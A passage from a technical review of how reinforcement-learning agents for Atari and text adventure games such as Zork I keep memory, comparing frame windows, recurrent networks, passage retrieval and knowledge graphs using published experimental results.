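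Research on Atari games clarifies which kinds of randomness matter. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which stores every history it has tried, follows the best one, and occasionally deviates from it. In the deterministic version of the game *Asterix*, it scored 6,909, against 3,501 for DQN, a standard Q-learning network. When they made the game repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one a quarter of the time, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123. They note that randomizing only each episode's starting position would not have had this effect, because everything after the start remains deterministic and methods like the Brute still do well.

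Repeated actions force an agent to watch the screen but require little memory, and DQN coped with only a few recent frames. An agent needs a longer memory when a fact varies between episodes, appears in the text once, and matters later.

Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that an agent trained on a limited set of conditions and tested on others faces a POMDP even if it sees the whole state at every step, because it doesn't know which of the possible worlds it is in. In a text adventure, the agent's belief covers every layout and puzzle the new game might have, and the agent can rule some out with each room description it reads. It has to fit exploration that was once spread over thousands of training episodes into one, and store the results somewhere other than its weights.

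When Madotto and colleagues trained a separate DRRN on each of 4,440 cooking games, the agents won 3,195 of them, or 72%. A single DRRN trained on one part of the games won 37 of 444 others, or 8%. A network that learned to imitate the sequences from Go-Explore won 85% of the games when trained on each one separately and 47% of the unseen ones. Memory explains only part of the drop on unseen games, since new games also have new objects and wording. But Madotto and colleagues noticed that rooms in different games often have very similar descriptions but require different commands, and the only information from earlier turns that their networks received was the last command and the game's reply to it.

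### Too little history and too much

An agent that keeps its entire history forgets nothing, but it can still perform poorly because many histories lead to the same state. The Brute, which keeps everything, scored 1 on *Freeway*, where DQN scores 32.

A player in the Living Room of Zork I can take the lantern and then the sword, or the sword and then the lantern. The result is the same, except perhaps for the order in which the inventory lists them. An agent that treats each history as a separate situation has to learn the value of "go down" twice. A player can pick up ten objects in 3,628,800 different orders and end up in the same state. If ten actions are available at every step, there are 10²⁰ action sequences of length 20. Yao and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps on eight copies of the game at once, enough for at most 40,000 such sequences.

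Gu and colleagues call the two errors under-extraction and over-extraction. Under-extraction takes too little from the history, which leads to state aliasing. Over-extraction takes too much, so a single state gets different representations depending on how the agent reached it. The agent's experience is then divided among so many representations that it rarely encounters the same one twice.

Fifty turns after the agent last saw the lantern, a good summary of the history should still show whether it was on the trophy case or on the grass. The summary should be the same regardless of the order in which the agent picked things up.

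| What the agent keeps | Distinguishes the two places after fifty turns | Treats the two orders as one |
|---|---|---|
| The latest text | No | Yes |
| The last four steps | No | Not until four more steps have passed |
| The whole history | Yes | No |
| The belief state | Yes | Yes |

The belief state passes both tests, but an agent can rarely compute it. Updating it requires T and O, which the agent doesn't know, and a probability for every hidden state. Twenty movable objects in a hundred rooms already have 10⁴⁰ possible arrangements. Kaelbling and colleagues describe having to list every state as a weakness of their own methods.

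The belief can also contain more than the agent needs. In the tiger problem it can be any of a long series of probabilities, but the agent does just as well with a counter. In Zork I it would include whether the leaflet is still in the mailbox, which hardly matters in a fight with the troll. Designers of practical agents therefore look for a simpler summary that keeps most of the distinctions that affect play. Gu and colleagues, for example, keep only the most recent description of each room, so the order of earlier events is lost.

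### Windows of recent steps

The simplest summary is a fixed window, in which the agent keeps only the last k steps. DQN made this standard for Atari games by using the last four frames. Machado and colleagues explain that a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, while a few frames show both. *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019) applies the idea to text games, using a history of descriptions and commands instead of frames.

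A window of the last k steps is enough when every fact that affects the next choice is either in that window or in the current text. How large k must be depends on the game and the strategy. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) generated games called Coin Collector, in which the player walks along a chain of rooms to find a coin at the far end. The easy version has no side rooms, so the agent only has to avoid going back the way it came, which it can do by remembering its previous command.

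The hard version adds two dead ends to each room on the path. One trained agent won nearly every hard game it had not seen before by remembering only its previous command, although the task seems to require a record of every exit already tried. Its rule was to take the next exit anticlockwise from the door it had just come in by. If it walks east into a room, it has come in by the west door, so it tries south. If that is a dead end, it walks back north and comes in by the south door, so it tries east next. The door it returns through shows which exit it has just tried, so it needs no longer record. Yuan and colleagues point out that this works only because the maps contain no loops. In a building with a circular corridor, an agent following the rule could walk round forever.

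The search for the key has no such trick, because the hall looks the same whichever room the agent has come from. There, each additional room in the window helps a little less than the one before:

| Most recent rooms the agent remembers | Average visits to find the key |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2.5 |

Three is enough because there are only four rooms, but no fixed window is always long enough for the lantern, since the player can spend one more turn elsewhere before needing to know where it is. A window also selects by age rather than relevance, so it can simultaneously make both errors that Gu and colleagues describe. With a window of four steps, the agent in the kitchen has lost track of the lantern but still treats arriving from the Living Room and arriving through the kitchen window as different situations. Remembering the lantern for fifty turns would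 take a window of fifty steps, most of which have nothing to do with the lantern.

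## Recurrent networks as memory

A recurrent network keeps a vector of fixed size, updates it after every game step and carries it through the episode. The vector can still hold information about the lantern after a window of fixed length would have dropped it. In training, the network has to learn which facts to write into the vector and how long to keep them.

### Carrying a vector between game steps

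At each step, the agent encodes the latest text as a vector xₜ. The network combines xₜ with the memory vector from the previous step, hₜ₋₁, to produce hₜ. It then computes the Q-values from hₜ and passes hₜ to the next step. The memory vector is all zeros at the start of an episode.

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give the rule by which a GRU makes this update:

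h̃ = tanh(W xₜ + U(g ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − z) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + z ⊙ h̃

The first line computes a candidate memory h̃ from the new text and the old memory. W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes the gates g and z, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from xₜ and hₜ₋₁. Gate g sets how much of the old memory enters the candidate, and gate z sets how much of the candidate replaces the old memory.

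Suppose the agent drops the lantern on the grass and the network records this by setting one entry of h to 1. The next fifty texts have nothing to do with the lantern, and the candidate for that entry is 0 each time. If z is 0.01 on every turn, the entry is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, after fifty turns, and later layers can still use it. If z is 0.1, the entry falls to about 0.005 and the fact is lost. The network therefore has to learn to keep z close to 0 for this entry on most texts and to raise it when the lantern moves.

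DRRN's GRUs run only along the words of one text. Yuan and colleagues' recurrent agent for text games uses two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older gated design than the GRU). The first runs along the words of the observation, and the average of its outputs is xₜ. The second runs once per game step and carries the memory. The first LSTM produces the same xₜ for the two identical kitchens, but the second can still lead to different Q-values because hₜ₋₁ differs.

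An agent with "LSTM" in its name may use the LSTM only to read the current observation. LSTM-DQN, which Karthik Narasimhan and colleagues designed for text games in 2015, does not take earlier observations or actions into account, as Yuan and colleagues point out. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, nevertheless cite it as evidence that recurrence helps in such games.

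Hausknecht and Stone's Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN) does carry memory from one step to the next. They replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and gave the network a single Atari frame at a time. It learned to play a version of *Pong* in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank, and some entries of its memory responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. On nine ordinary Atari games, it did about as well overall as DQN with four frames. It did much better on *Frostbite*, much worse on *Beam Rider*, and not clearly differently on the rest. They concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking the same length of history. But four frames are enough for all nine games, so a longer memory could add little.

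### Replaying sequences

DRRN stores each step separately in its replay memory and trains on steps drawn at random. A recurrent agent cannot learn from a single stored step alone, because its Q-values also depend on hₜ₋₁, which is computed from every earlier step in the episode. So its replay memory has to keep the steps in order, and training has to draw sequences.

Each sequence needs a starting vector. Hausknecht and Stone tried replaying whole episodes from the first step, where a vector of zeros is correct, and replaying from a random point in the episode, also starting with zeros. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2018) notes that the second method takes much less computation. However, it gives the network an incorrect memory at the start of every sequence. The two methods performed similarly on Atari, but this is weak evidence about games where the agent needs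 a fact from much earlier.

Yuan and colleagues added a warm-up. They drew sequences of eight steps, set the starting memory to zeros, used the first four steps only to build up a plausible memory, and corrected the Q-values on the last four. Another option is to save the agent's memory vector from when it played each step. But by the time training draws that step, the weights have changed, and the current network would have produced a different vector. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this mismatch and developed a better training method. Their recurrent agent quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games.

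Sequence length limits what the network can learn to remember. If the agent takes the wrong exit from the kitchen, the correction has to reach the step where the network processed the text about dropping the lantern, perhaps fifty steps earlier. Backpropagation through time passes the correction back one step at a time and stops at the start of the replayed sequence. With sequences of eight steps, no correction can link a command to a text more than seven steps older. The network might still hold a fact for longer during play. Hausknecht and Stone cite evidence that LSTMs trained on short sequences can work on longer ones, but warn that starting each sequence with a hidden state of zeros makes long links harder to learn.

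### Coin Collector with and without recurrence

Yuan and colleagues compared two agents on their Coin Collector games, one that carries a memory vector between steps and one that does not. Both agents read the current text and the previous command, then choose among ten two-word commands, five of which the game accepts. The games come in easy, medium and hard versions, and the medium version has one dead end per room. A game's level is the number of steps on the shortest route to the coin.

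Neither agent learned even simple games from the coin alone, so Yuan and colleagues added a reward for exploring. They tried two versions:

- The cumulative bonus is n^(−1/3), where n is the number of times the agent has read the current text since training began. It pays 1 the first time, 0.5 the eighth time and 0.1 the thousandth time.
- The episodic bonus pays 1 the first time the agent reads a text in each episode and nothing after that.

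The episodic bonus makes rewards depend on history. The agent receives 1 for entering a room it has not yet visited in the episode and 0 for returning to one, so it needs memory to predict the bonus. Yuan and colleagues hoped that this would teach the recurrent agent to use its memory.

On single games, the cumulative bonus helped somewhat, and the two agents did about equally well with it. On harder games it helped less, while the episodic bonus remained very useful and recurrence became so. The pattern was similar when one agent had to learn up to 100 level-10 games at once. The comparison with no bonus is harder to interpret because the agents with a bonus also had a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about a thousandth of its value, so these agents were mostly learning to find new rooms. Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas (2021), in *A Survey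 of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, criticize the bonus for favouring this search for unseen states over any broader knowledge of the game.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the agents on games they had not seen, ten at each level, with the bonus switched off and no further learning. After training on 500 easy games of level 10, both agents solved unseen easy games of level 30 almost perfectly. When trained on fewer games, the recurrent agent did better than the non-recurrent one.

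On the hard games, by contrast, the agent without recurrence did better, winning nearly every unseen game by taking exits in anticlockwise order. Both agents memorized all 500 training games, and further training eventually made them worse on new ones, so Yuan and colleagues used ten separate games to choose the best version of each. The recurrent agent also read the previous command, so it could have learned the same anticlockwise rule. It improved when the researchers added the text of the previous four steps to its input, which suggests that its memory vector had not kept those steps in a usable form. Eight-step sequences were probably long enough here, since visiting both dead ends of a room and coming back takes only four moves.

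### Recurrent agents in McCallum's maze

El Asri and Trischler looked for failures inside the recurrent network. They used McCallum's maze, in which the best route is left at the start and then right, but told the agent which junction it was at. Any confusion between the two later junctions, x₁ and x₂, therefore had to arise in the network.

They trained most of their agents with REINFORCE, which learns probabilities for actions instead of Q-values. After each episode, it changes the probability of every action the agent took in proportion to the total reward from that step onwards. An optional baseline predicts that total and is subtracted from it, so that only results better than expected make an action more likely. An optional entropy bonus rewards the network for keeping its probabilities spread out, so that it keeps exploring.

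Each run lasted 2,000 episodes of two moves. In every run that failed, the agent went right twice, for a total reward of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The table gives the number of failures in 50 runs:

| Training method | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 14 | 10 |
| REINFORCE with an entropy bonus | 6 | 1 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline from a separate network | 17 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline from the same network | 11 | 0 |
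| DQN | 5 | 2 |

The paper's text gives DQN's failure rates as 4% and 2%, but these counts amount to 10% and 4%. Two networks without recurrence, one with a hidden layer, never failed when trained with plain REINFORCE.

El Asri and Trischler argue that REINFORCE leads the network to merge x₁ and x₂ because the best action is the same at both. DQN should avoid this because its network has to output the values of the two junctions, which differ. As evidence, they measured the distance between the network's memory vectors at x₁ and x₂. In a failed run the distance soon fell to zero, and in a successful run it grew while the agent was learning to go left. When they changed the rewards so that left was best at x₁, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed 4 times.

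In a second maze, each move had two tokens, such as "right, left", and the first token at the start determined where the agent went. A GRU trained with plain REINFORCE failed 5 times in 50 when the best moves at x₁ and x₂ began with different tokens, 15 times when they shared only the first token, and 46 times when they were identical.

DQN's advantage in the first maze may come from exploration, because DQN sometimes acted at random while plain REINFORCE had no added exploration. With the entropy bonus, the REINFORCE agents failed 7 times in total, as often as the DQN agents.

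### Merged junctions or a spreading action

Merging x₁ and x₂ should not by itself prevent REINFORCE from finding the better route, because REINFORCE updates the opening move using the reward for the whole episode, whereas McCallum's Q-learning agent relies on a shared estimate. The REINFORCE agent also makes its first move before it reaches either merged junction.

The distances do not show whether merging the two junctions causes the bad policy or results from it. In the successful run, the distance also fell back almost to zero once the agent stopped visiting x₁. An agent that always starts by going right stops visiting x₂, so the bad policy may cause its network to merge the two junctions.

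Another possible explanation is that the agent settles on starting right too soon, because starting right earns more on average while the agent still turns at random at the second junction. The average pull back towards left is proportional to q(1 − q) × 0.1, where q is the probability of starting right and 0.1 is the difference in reward. At q = 0.99, this pull is about 25 times weaker than at q = 0.5. But changing the best action at x₁ cut the LSTM's failures from 14 to 0 without changing the average reward for random turns, so something about sharing the best action must also matter.

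Training at the later junctions may have made the network more likely to choose "right" at the start too. "Right" earns a reward at both later junctions, so REINFORCE keeps making it more likely there. In a recurrent network, the memory vector at the second junction is partly a copy of the vector at the start. Training therefore also shifts the starting vector towards values that produce "right", and the same output layer turns that vector into the first move. The networks without recurrence have no such link between the two moves, which fits the fact that they never failed. The LSTM's 17 failures with a separate baseline are harder to explain, since a good baseline should stop training from reinforcing "right" once the baseline predicts the reward.

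The published experiments cannot distinguish merging from spreading, because the action that x₁ and x₂ share is always the wrong one at the start. Swapping the labels at both later junctions, so that left is best everywhere, would distinguish them. If merging causes the failures, they should continue after the swap, whereas an action that spreads would now help the agent. El Asri and Trischler report no reward scheme in which left is best everywhere.

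Their experiment with a text game looks more like spreading. In this small TextWorld game, the agent starts in a bedroom and has to put a bottle of shampoo in a chest in the bathroom. The solution takes eleven commands and includes "go west" twice, first to fetch a blue key and later to bring the shampoo. One LSTM reads the observation, which includes the inventory, and another carries the history from step to step. The agent chooses from a list of valid actions and gains a point for each command that brings it closer to the goal. El Asri and Trischler trained it 50 times for 500 episodes with variants of REINFORCE:

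| Training method | Mean score | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus and baseline | 10.16 | 3 |
| Entropy bonus only | 9.96 | 22 |
| Baseline only | 7.13 | 45 |

The typical error came at the last step, when the agent had opened the right chest but went east instead of putting the shampoo in it. "Go east" had been the correct command after the first trip west, once the agent had the blue key. This error became more likely as the memory vectors for the two trips grew more alike. Here the two situations call for different commands, so merging them does harm under any training method. The agent could have distinguished the two trips by the history the network carried or by the inventory, but most agents without the entropy bonus never learned to use either.

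### Short windows in recent Jericho agents

Some recent agents trained on Jericho have replaced the recurrent vector with a transformer, which compares the current step directly with each stored earlier step. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines two models. The first is a transformer world model that predicts rewards and the encoding of the next observation, so the agent can search several moves ahead before it acts. The second is a 3-billion-parameter language model that takes the recent history as text input and rates the valid actions. The search starts from the average of the two models' probabilities.

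The transformer receives the last ten steps in training but only the last four when Xiong and colleagues test it. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) also uses four steps on the same four games, *Detective*, *Acorncourt*, *Omniquest* and *Zork I*. Both windows are far shorter than the fifty turns of the lantern example, and an episode of *Zork I* can last 500 steps. The agents have therefore returned to a fixed window, though with a better network to process it. PriorZero learned faster than its predecessor UniZero on *Acorncourt* and *Omniquest*, and finished higher on *Detective* and *Zork I*. But both agents use the same world model, and none of the variants that Xiong and colleagues tested changes the length of the history, so the gains don't measure the effect of memory.

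The evidence against recurrence in these agents comes from the Atari game *Pong*. *UniZero* (2024) compares the transformer with a version that uses a GRU, which learned poorly, and attributes this to the GRU's limited memory. That explanation is doubtful because the experimenters reset the GRU's vector at intervals equal to the length of the transformer's window. The GRU therefore had no history just after each reset, while the transformer always had its full window. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the agent sees a signal once and has to repeat it after a delay. A GRU succeeded every time with a delay of 128 steps, and a newer recurrent design, the linear recurrent unit, did so with a delay of 512.

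Outside text games, recurrence is still widely used. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the effect of transformers in reinforcement learning "more modest" than in supervised learning, partly because the computation needed to compare steps grows with the square of their number. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that transformers have no explicit way to forget selectively. But *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes a bottleneck in recurrent networks, which must fit everything the agent remembers into a fixed-size vector.

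Wang and colleagues also found that the recurrent part may need little training. They left its weights at their random starting values and trained only the layers around it. On 18 tasks that require memory, the frozen linear unit scored 0.464 on average, against 0.458 for the trained one, while a frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score. In the delay test, the frozen GRU matched the trained one at 128 steps. A random network can therefore retain a signal that the other layers can learn to read. However, the delay test is easier than a text adventure because the observations after the signal are all zeros, whereas each step in Zork I would bring new text that changes the vector.

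An example from PriorZero shows that holding the right history is not enough either. In *Detective*, the agent had twice walked north from a hallway into an empty closet and back. A window of four steps would have included both visits, neither of which had earned any points. The world model still gave north a probability of 0.59 and west, the way out of the loop, only 0.24. The language model gave west 0.95, which raised the average of the two models' probabilities for west to about 0.6 and turned the search in that direction. Yet the same language model played *Detective* badly when Xiong and colleagues let it choose every command by itself without training, even with the previous 25 steps in its prompt.

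## Retrieved passages, maps and graphs

A recurrent network stores the past as a vector of numbers that a person can't read, but an agent can instead store it as text or facts. Some agents keep every earlier observation and fetch a few of them when choosing a command. Others turn the history into a structured summary, such as a list of facts, and update it after every step. Gu and colleagues' location map, which they later compared with several of these agents, does some of both, since it keeps the latest description of each room word for word. Agents that fetch passages have to find the right ones, while those that keep a summary have to notice when part of it stops being true.

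### Fetching passages that share an object

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called MPRC-DQN that fetches old passages. Their example is the fight with the troll in Zork I, where the right command depends on the effect of the last blow. MPRC-DQN looks for the text that reported it as follows:

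1. A language-processing tool picks out the objects in the current text, which includes the room description and the inventory.
2. The agent searches its record for earlier observations that mention at least one of those objects.
3. It keeps the K most recent of them. In the main experiments, K is 2.
4. It sorts them by time and joins them to the current text, with a special marker between steps.

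During the fight, the current text mentions the troll, so the agent fetches the last two observations that mention him, which usually report the previous two blows.

Matching on any shared object may weaken the rule. If a player carries a sword, every inventory lists it. Unless the search ignores carried objects, every recent observation counts as a match, and the agent retrieves the last two steps.

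The rule also fails in the kitchen example, where the agent needs to know where the lantern is. This kind of retrieval can only find earlier passages about things the current text mentions, and the kitchen text doesn't mention a lantern.

The agent scores commands with a method from reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from a passage. The joined text serves as the passage, and a command template such as "hit _ with _" serves as the question. The network compares every word of the template with every word of the text, which gives each word of the text a vector that depends on the verb. To evaluate "hit troll with sword", it averages the vectors for all occurrences of "troll", does the same for "sword", and computes a Q-value from the two averages. Because "troll" also occurs in the fetched passages, its average includes information about the troll from those passages. DRRN,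 by contrast, compresses the whole text into one vector before combining it with any command.

### What the old passages add to the score

Guo and colleagues trained MPRC-DQN on 33 Jericho games, with the same handicaps as DRRN and the same limit of 100 steps per episode. To isolate the effect of history, they also trained RC-DQN, the same model without the old passages. MPRC-DQN had the best score of all the agents, or tied for it, on 21 games, and RC-DQN did on 17.

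These counts exaggerate the difference between the two, because many games are ties and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Compared directly, MPRC-DQN scored higher than RC-DQN on 9 games, lower on 4 and the same on 20. The table shows some of the games where they differed:

| Game (maximum score) | DRRN | RC-DQN, current text only | MPRC-DQN, with old passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure (350) | 36 | 36 | 63.9 |
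| Detective (360) | 197.8 | 291.3 | 317.7 |
| Zork III (7) | 0.5 | 2.83 | 3.63 |
| Zork I (350) | 32.6 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
| Dragon (25) | −3.5 | 4.84 | 0.04 |

On *Adventure*, only the agent that retrieved old passages scored above the starting 36 points. On *Zork I*, the passages made no real difference.

Most of the improvement over DRRN came from reading the current text better. Averaged over thirty-two games, RC-DQN's normalized score is about 4.1 percentage points above DRRN's, and adding old passages raises it by about 0.4 more. These averages exclude *Ztuu*, where the agent found a loop that gives unlimited points. Guo and colleagues also report that MPRC-DQN learned faster than RC-DQN. The 100-step limit may have kept the gain from history small, since few facts had time to become old.

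Guo and colleagues also tested whether choosing passages by object matters, by giving the agent the latest K observations regardless of their content. On Zork I, this agent did not differ significantly from RC-DQN at the beginning of learning. They suggest two reasons: consecutive texts add little new information about objects, and the latest texts vary more as the agent's policy changes during training. This evidence comes from a single game, in which choosing by object did not raise the final score either.

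### Turning the history into facts

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. The fact (living room, has, lantern) links two nodes, "living room" and "lantern", by the relation "has". Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2018), in *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a graph to an agent they called KG-DQN. A general-purpose program extracts facts from each new text, and a few hand-written rules do the rest:

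- Link the current room to the items and exits that the text mentions.
- After a move, link the two rooms. Going east from the basement to the chamber adds (chamber, east of, basement).
- At every step, delete all facts about the player, whose node is "you", except for the inventory.
- Keep everything else.

The agent then has to turn a graph of changing size into an input of fixed size. Each node starts as the average of the word vectors for its name. A graph attention layer adds a weighted average of the vectors of nearby nodes, using weights that the network learns. The network combines all the nodes into one vector and joins it to a vector for the current text. The two identical kitchens can then produce different Q-values because their graphs link the lantern to different places.

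KG-DQN also uses the graph to shorten its list of commands. A command gets one point for each of its objects that is in the graph and another if the graph connects them, and the agent considers only the highest-scoring commands. It occasionally tries one from the full list, because the quest may need an object that isn't in the graph yet.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl tested the agent in TextWorld houses with ten and twenty rooms. In the smaller house, it reached the maximum reward about 40% faster in training than LSTM-DQN, which has no memory of earlier steps. But once trained, it did not finish the quest any sooner. It needed an average of 73.7 commands in the smaller house, against 72.4 for LSTM-DQN, and 265.9 in the larger one, against 260.3. An agent that knew the solution would need 5 commands in the smaller house and 10 in the larger one.

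"Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes KG-DQN's faster learning to the graph's "persistent memory", because every version of KG-DQN had the graph and all of them learned at about the same rate. The experiment doesn't establish this, because each agent trained and played in the same house, so its weights could store the layout. The graph may have helped only by presenting the current text in a tidier form.

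### KG-A2C on Jericho games

*Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) adapted the graph to Jericho's human-written games. Its agent, KG-A2C, collects the nouns and adjectives in the current text and tries the command "examine" on each. The words that the game recognizes become nodes. The agent links each node to "you" if it is carrying the object and to the current room otherwise. It also records how rooms connect, so moving down from the kitchen to the cellar adds (kitchen, down, cellar).

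The agent learns by a method similar to REINFORCE with a baseline. It builds each command by choosing a template and then filling the blanks. The graph is part of the agent's input and also limits what can fill the blanks. The agent can use only objects in the graph, plus a few it adds at random in case the game requires a word it hasn't recorded.

KG-A2C matched or beat TDQN, which also builds its own commands, on 23 of 28 games, and scored 34 to TDQN's 9.9 on Zork I. It did not clearly beat DRRN, which keeps no history but picks from the list of valid actions. In the scores that Guo and colleagues collected for the same 28 games, KG-A2C and DRRN each lead on 10 and tie on 8.

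To find out what the graph contributed, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht trained versions of the agent on Zork I without the graph as input, without the filter, and without either. All of them ended at about 34 points, although those that used the graph in some way learned slightly faster. An agent can get 34 points by collecting most of the rewards that don't require fighting the troll.

The version without a graph still had a memory. KG-A2C's recurrent networks start each step with the vectors from the end of the previous step, so every version can carry information between steps. The comparison suggests that a graph adds little to a recurrent agent in the first part of Zork I, but it can't show how an agent would do without any memory.

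They also removed only the filter on all 28 games. According to the game-by-game scores, the filter helped on 9 games and hurt on 7, though the paper's text gives 10 and 6. Some differences were large. The agent scored 207.9 on *Detective* with the filter and 141 without it, but on *Deephome* it scored 1 with the filter and 29.2 without it.

### Facts that stop being true

Osborne and colleagues describe the graph as eventually converging to an accurate picture of the whole game state as the agent explores. This works if the world stays the same or if something removes the facts that are no longer true. KG-DQN's rules remove facts about the player but not about rooms, as the lantern shows:

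| What happens | Fact the agent adds | False facts still in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the Living Room | (living room, has, lantern) | None |
| It takes the lantern | (you, have, lantern) | (living room, has, lantern) |
| It drops the lantern behind the house | (behind house, has, lantern) | (living room, has, lantern) |

When the agent is back in the kitchen, the graph gives two locations for the lantern, one to the west and one to the east, so the agent can't tell which way to go even though it has remembered everything.

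One remedy is a rule that deletes an object's old location whenever the agent sees it somewhere else. The designer has to know which facts cannot both be true. A lantern can be in only one room, but a room can have several exits, so a new exit should not delete an old one. Opening a door should delete the fact that it is closed but keep the fact that it leads north.

Other changes happen out of the agent's sight. In Zork I, the thief may take an item the agent left in another room. No text will contradict the item's stored location until the agent goes back, so no deletion rule can help before then.

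Passages become outdated in the same way. An early description of the Living Room still lists the lantern after the agent has moved it. Guo and colleagues prefer the most recent matches for this reason, and because the passages are in chronological order, the network can learn to rely on the later one. The agent never has to delete anything, but the network has to resolve the contradiction every time it reads the passages, and it has to learn how from the game's rewards.

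### Learning to update the graph

Later designers used trained models for more of this work. In *Q\*BERT*, the agent from *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020), a language model fills a graph like KG-A2C's by answering questions about the current text. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) also trained a network to determine how the graph should change.

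The agent GATA gives every possible link a strength between −1 and 1. The designers supply 10 relations and 99 entities, so the graph has 10 × 99 × 99, or 98,010, numbers. At each step, a network uses the old graph, the new text and the last command to compute a change. A GRU uses the change to update a memory vector, and another network turns that vector into the new graph. GATA therefore doesn't need a rule for deleting facts. It can weaken the link between the lantern and the Living Room as it strengthens the link between the lantern and the grass. The designers call this a belief graph, but its numbers are not probabilities of hidden states, so it is not a belief state in the exact sense.

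Before GATA plays for rewards, its graph updater trains on recorded games. In one version, a second network has to reproduce the current text from the updater's graph and the last command. In another, the second network has to tell the real text from one drawn at random. The updater has already read the current text when it produces the graph, so it can do well at both tasks by copying that text into the graph. Neither task directly rewards it for remembering a lantern's location for fifty turns. Adhikari and colleagues then fix the updater's weights, so rewards from the game can't teach it what to remember.

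GATA was tested on cooking games it had not seen in training. The games place the ingredients at random, and the agent has to find the recipe during play, so unlike KG-DQN it can't rely on a layout stored in its weights. Slicing a carrot that should be diced ends the game. The best version of GATA outperformed text-only agents by an average of 24.2% across more than 500 games. The text-only agents included a recurrent one, which also has memory, so the gain can't be explained simply by GATA having memory.

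*Generalization in Text-based Games via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Fang and colleagues (2021), describes an agent that discards the text. It chooses a goal from the graph, such as "find purple potato", and then uses the graph and the goal to choose commands. This is possible in TextWorld, where a graph can represent the full state of any generated game. In a human-written game, the agent would miss any clue that the graph has no relation for.

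### Facts linked to the passages they came from

*AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, Ariadne, that stores both passages and facts. Ariadne uses the language model GPT-4 to extract facts from each text. It collects the stored facts about the same objects, uses the model to identify which of them the new text has made outdated, and deletes those. It then adds the new facts and the complete text, and links the text to every fact that came from it.

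To recall something, the agent finds the stored facts closest in meaning to its query, then follows links from them to related facts. This could solve the kitchen problem that MPRC-DQN can't solve, because the query can come from the agent's plan. If the plan is to fetch the lantern, the agent can search for the lantern even when the current text doesn't mention it.

The facts it finds then lead to old passages. If a passage produced N facts and the search found n of them, its score is

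(n / N) × log₂ N

A passage with 8 facts, of which the search found 4, scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A passage with 2 facts, both found, scores 1. A passage with a single fact scores 0, because it is unlikely to add anything to the fact itself. The agent retrieves the passages with the highest scores.

Anokhin and colleagues compared this with other kinds of memory while keeping the same modules for planning and choosing commands. The alternatives included the full history, a running summary, and retrieval of passages similar to the current text and plan. They used three types of TextWorld game, and different parts of the memory mattered in each:

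- In Treasure Hunt, keys and clues in a series of rooms lead to a treasure. Ariadne solved the 12-room version in about fifty steps, and none of the alternatives solved it. It also completed a version with 36 rooms and 7 keys.
- In Cleaning, the agent returns 11 misplaced items to their proper rooms. Items move often, so it was more important to remove old locations than to keep every detail. The stored passages helped less here, and so did the full history.
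- In Cooking, the agent follows a recipe, and any mistake makes the game impossible to complete. Here the stored passages were particularly important.

A list of current facts seems to work well for tracking objects that move, but exact instructions are safer kept in their original words. For example, a recipe may require dicing a carrot and then frying it, and a model that reduces the recipe to facts may lose the order of the steps.

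Two features of the experiment favour Ariadne. The results average the best three of five attempts, which can hide unreliable play, though the same rule applied to the other agents. Ariadne could also use its graph to find a route to a distant room and go there with a single command, which agents with unstructured memories couldn't do. Some of its advantage may therefore come from navigation.

Ariadne also played NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. An earlier agent, NetPlay, received a description of the whole explored level at every step. Ariadne received a description of only its current room or corridor and had to remember the rest, but its scores were comparable to NetPlay's.

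This memory takes much more computation than MPRC-DQN's, because the language model has to extract facts, check for outdated ones, plan and choose a command at every step. Errors in extracting or checking facts can also mislead the agent for many turns. If the model deletes a fact by mistake, the graph no longer contains it, and the agent may not retrieve the stored passage that still does.

### Recording where the key was not

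An agent searching four rooms for a key needs to remember which rooms didn't contain it. A graph of what the agent has seen doesn't automatically include this, since a room without the key produces no fact about the key. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) stores such failures explicitly.

The agent plans with Fast Downward, a conventional search program, rather than with a language model. Fast Downward uses a file of rules for what each action requires and changes, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A small language model is fine-tuned to translate the game's text into facts and the planned actions into commands.

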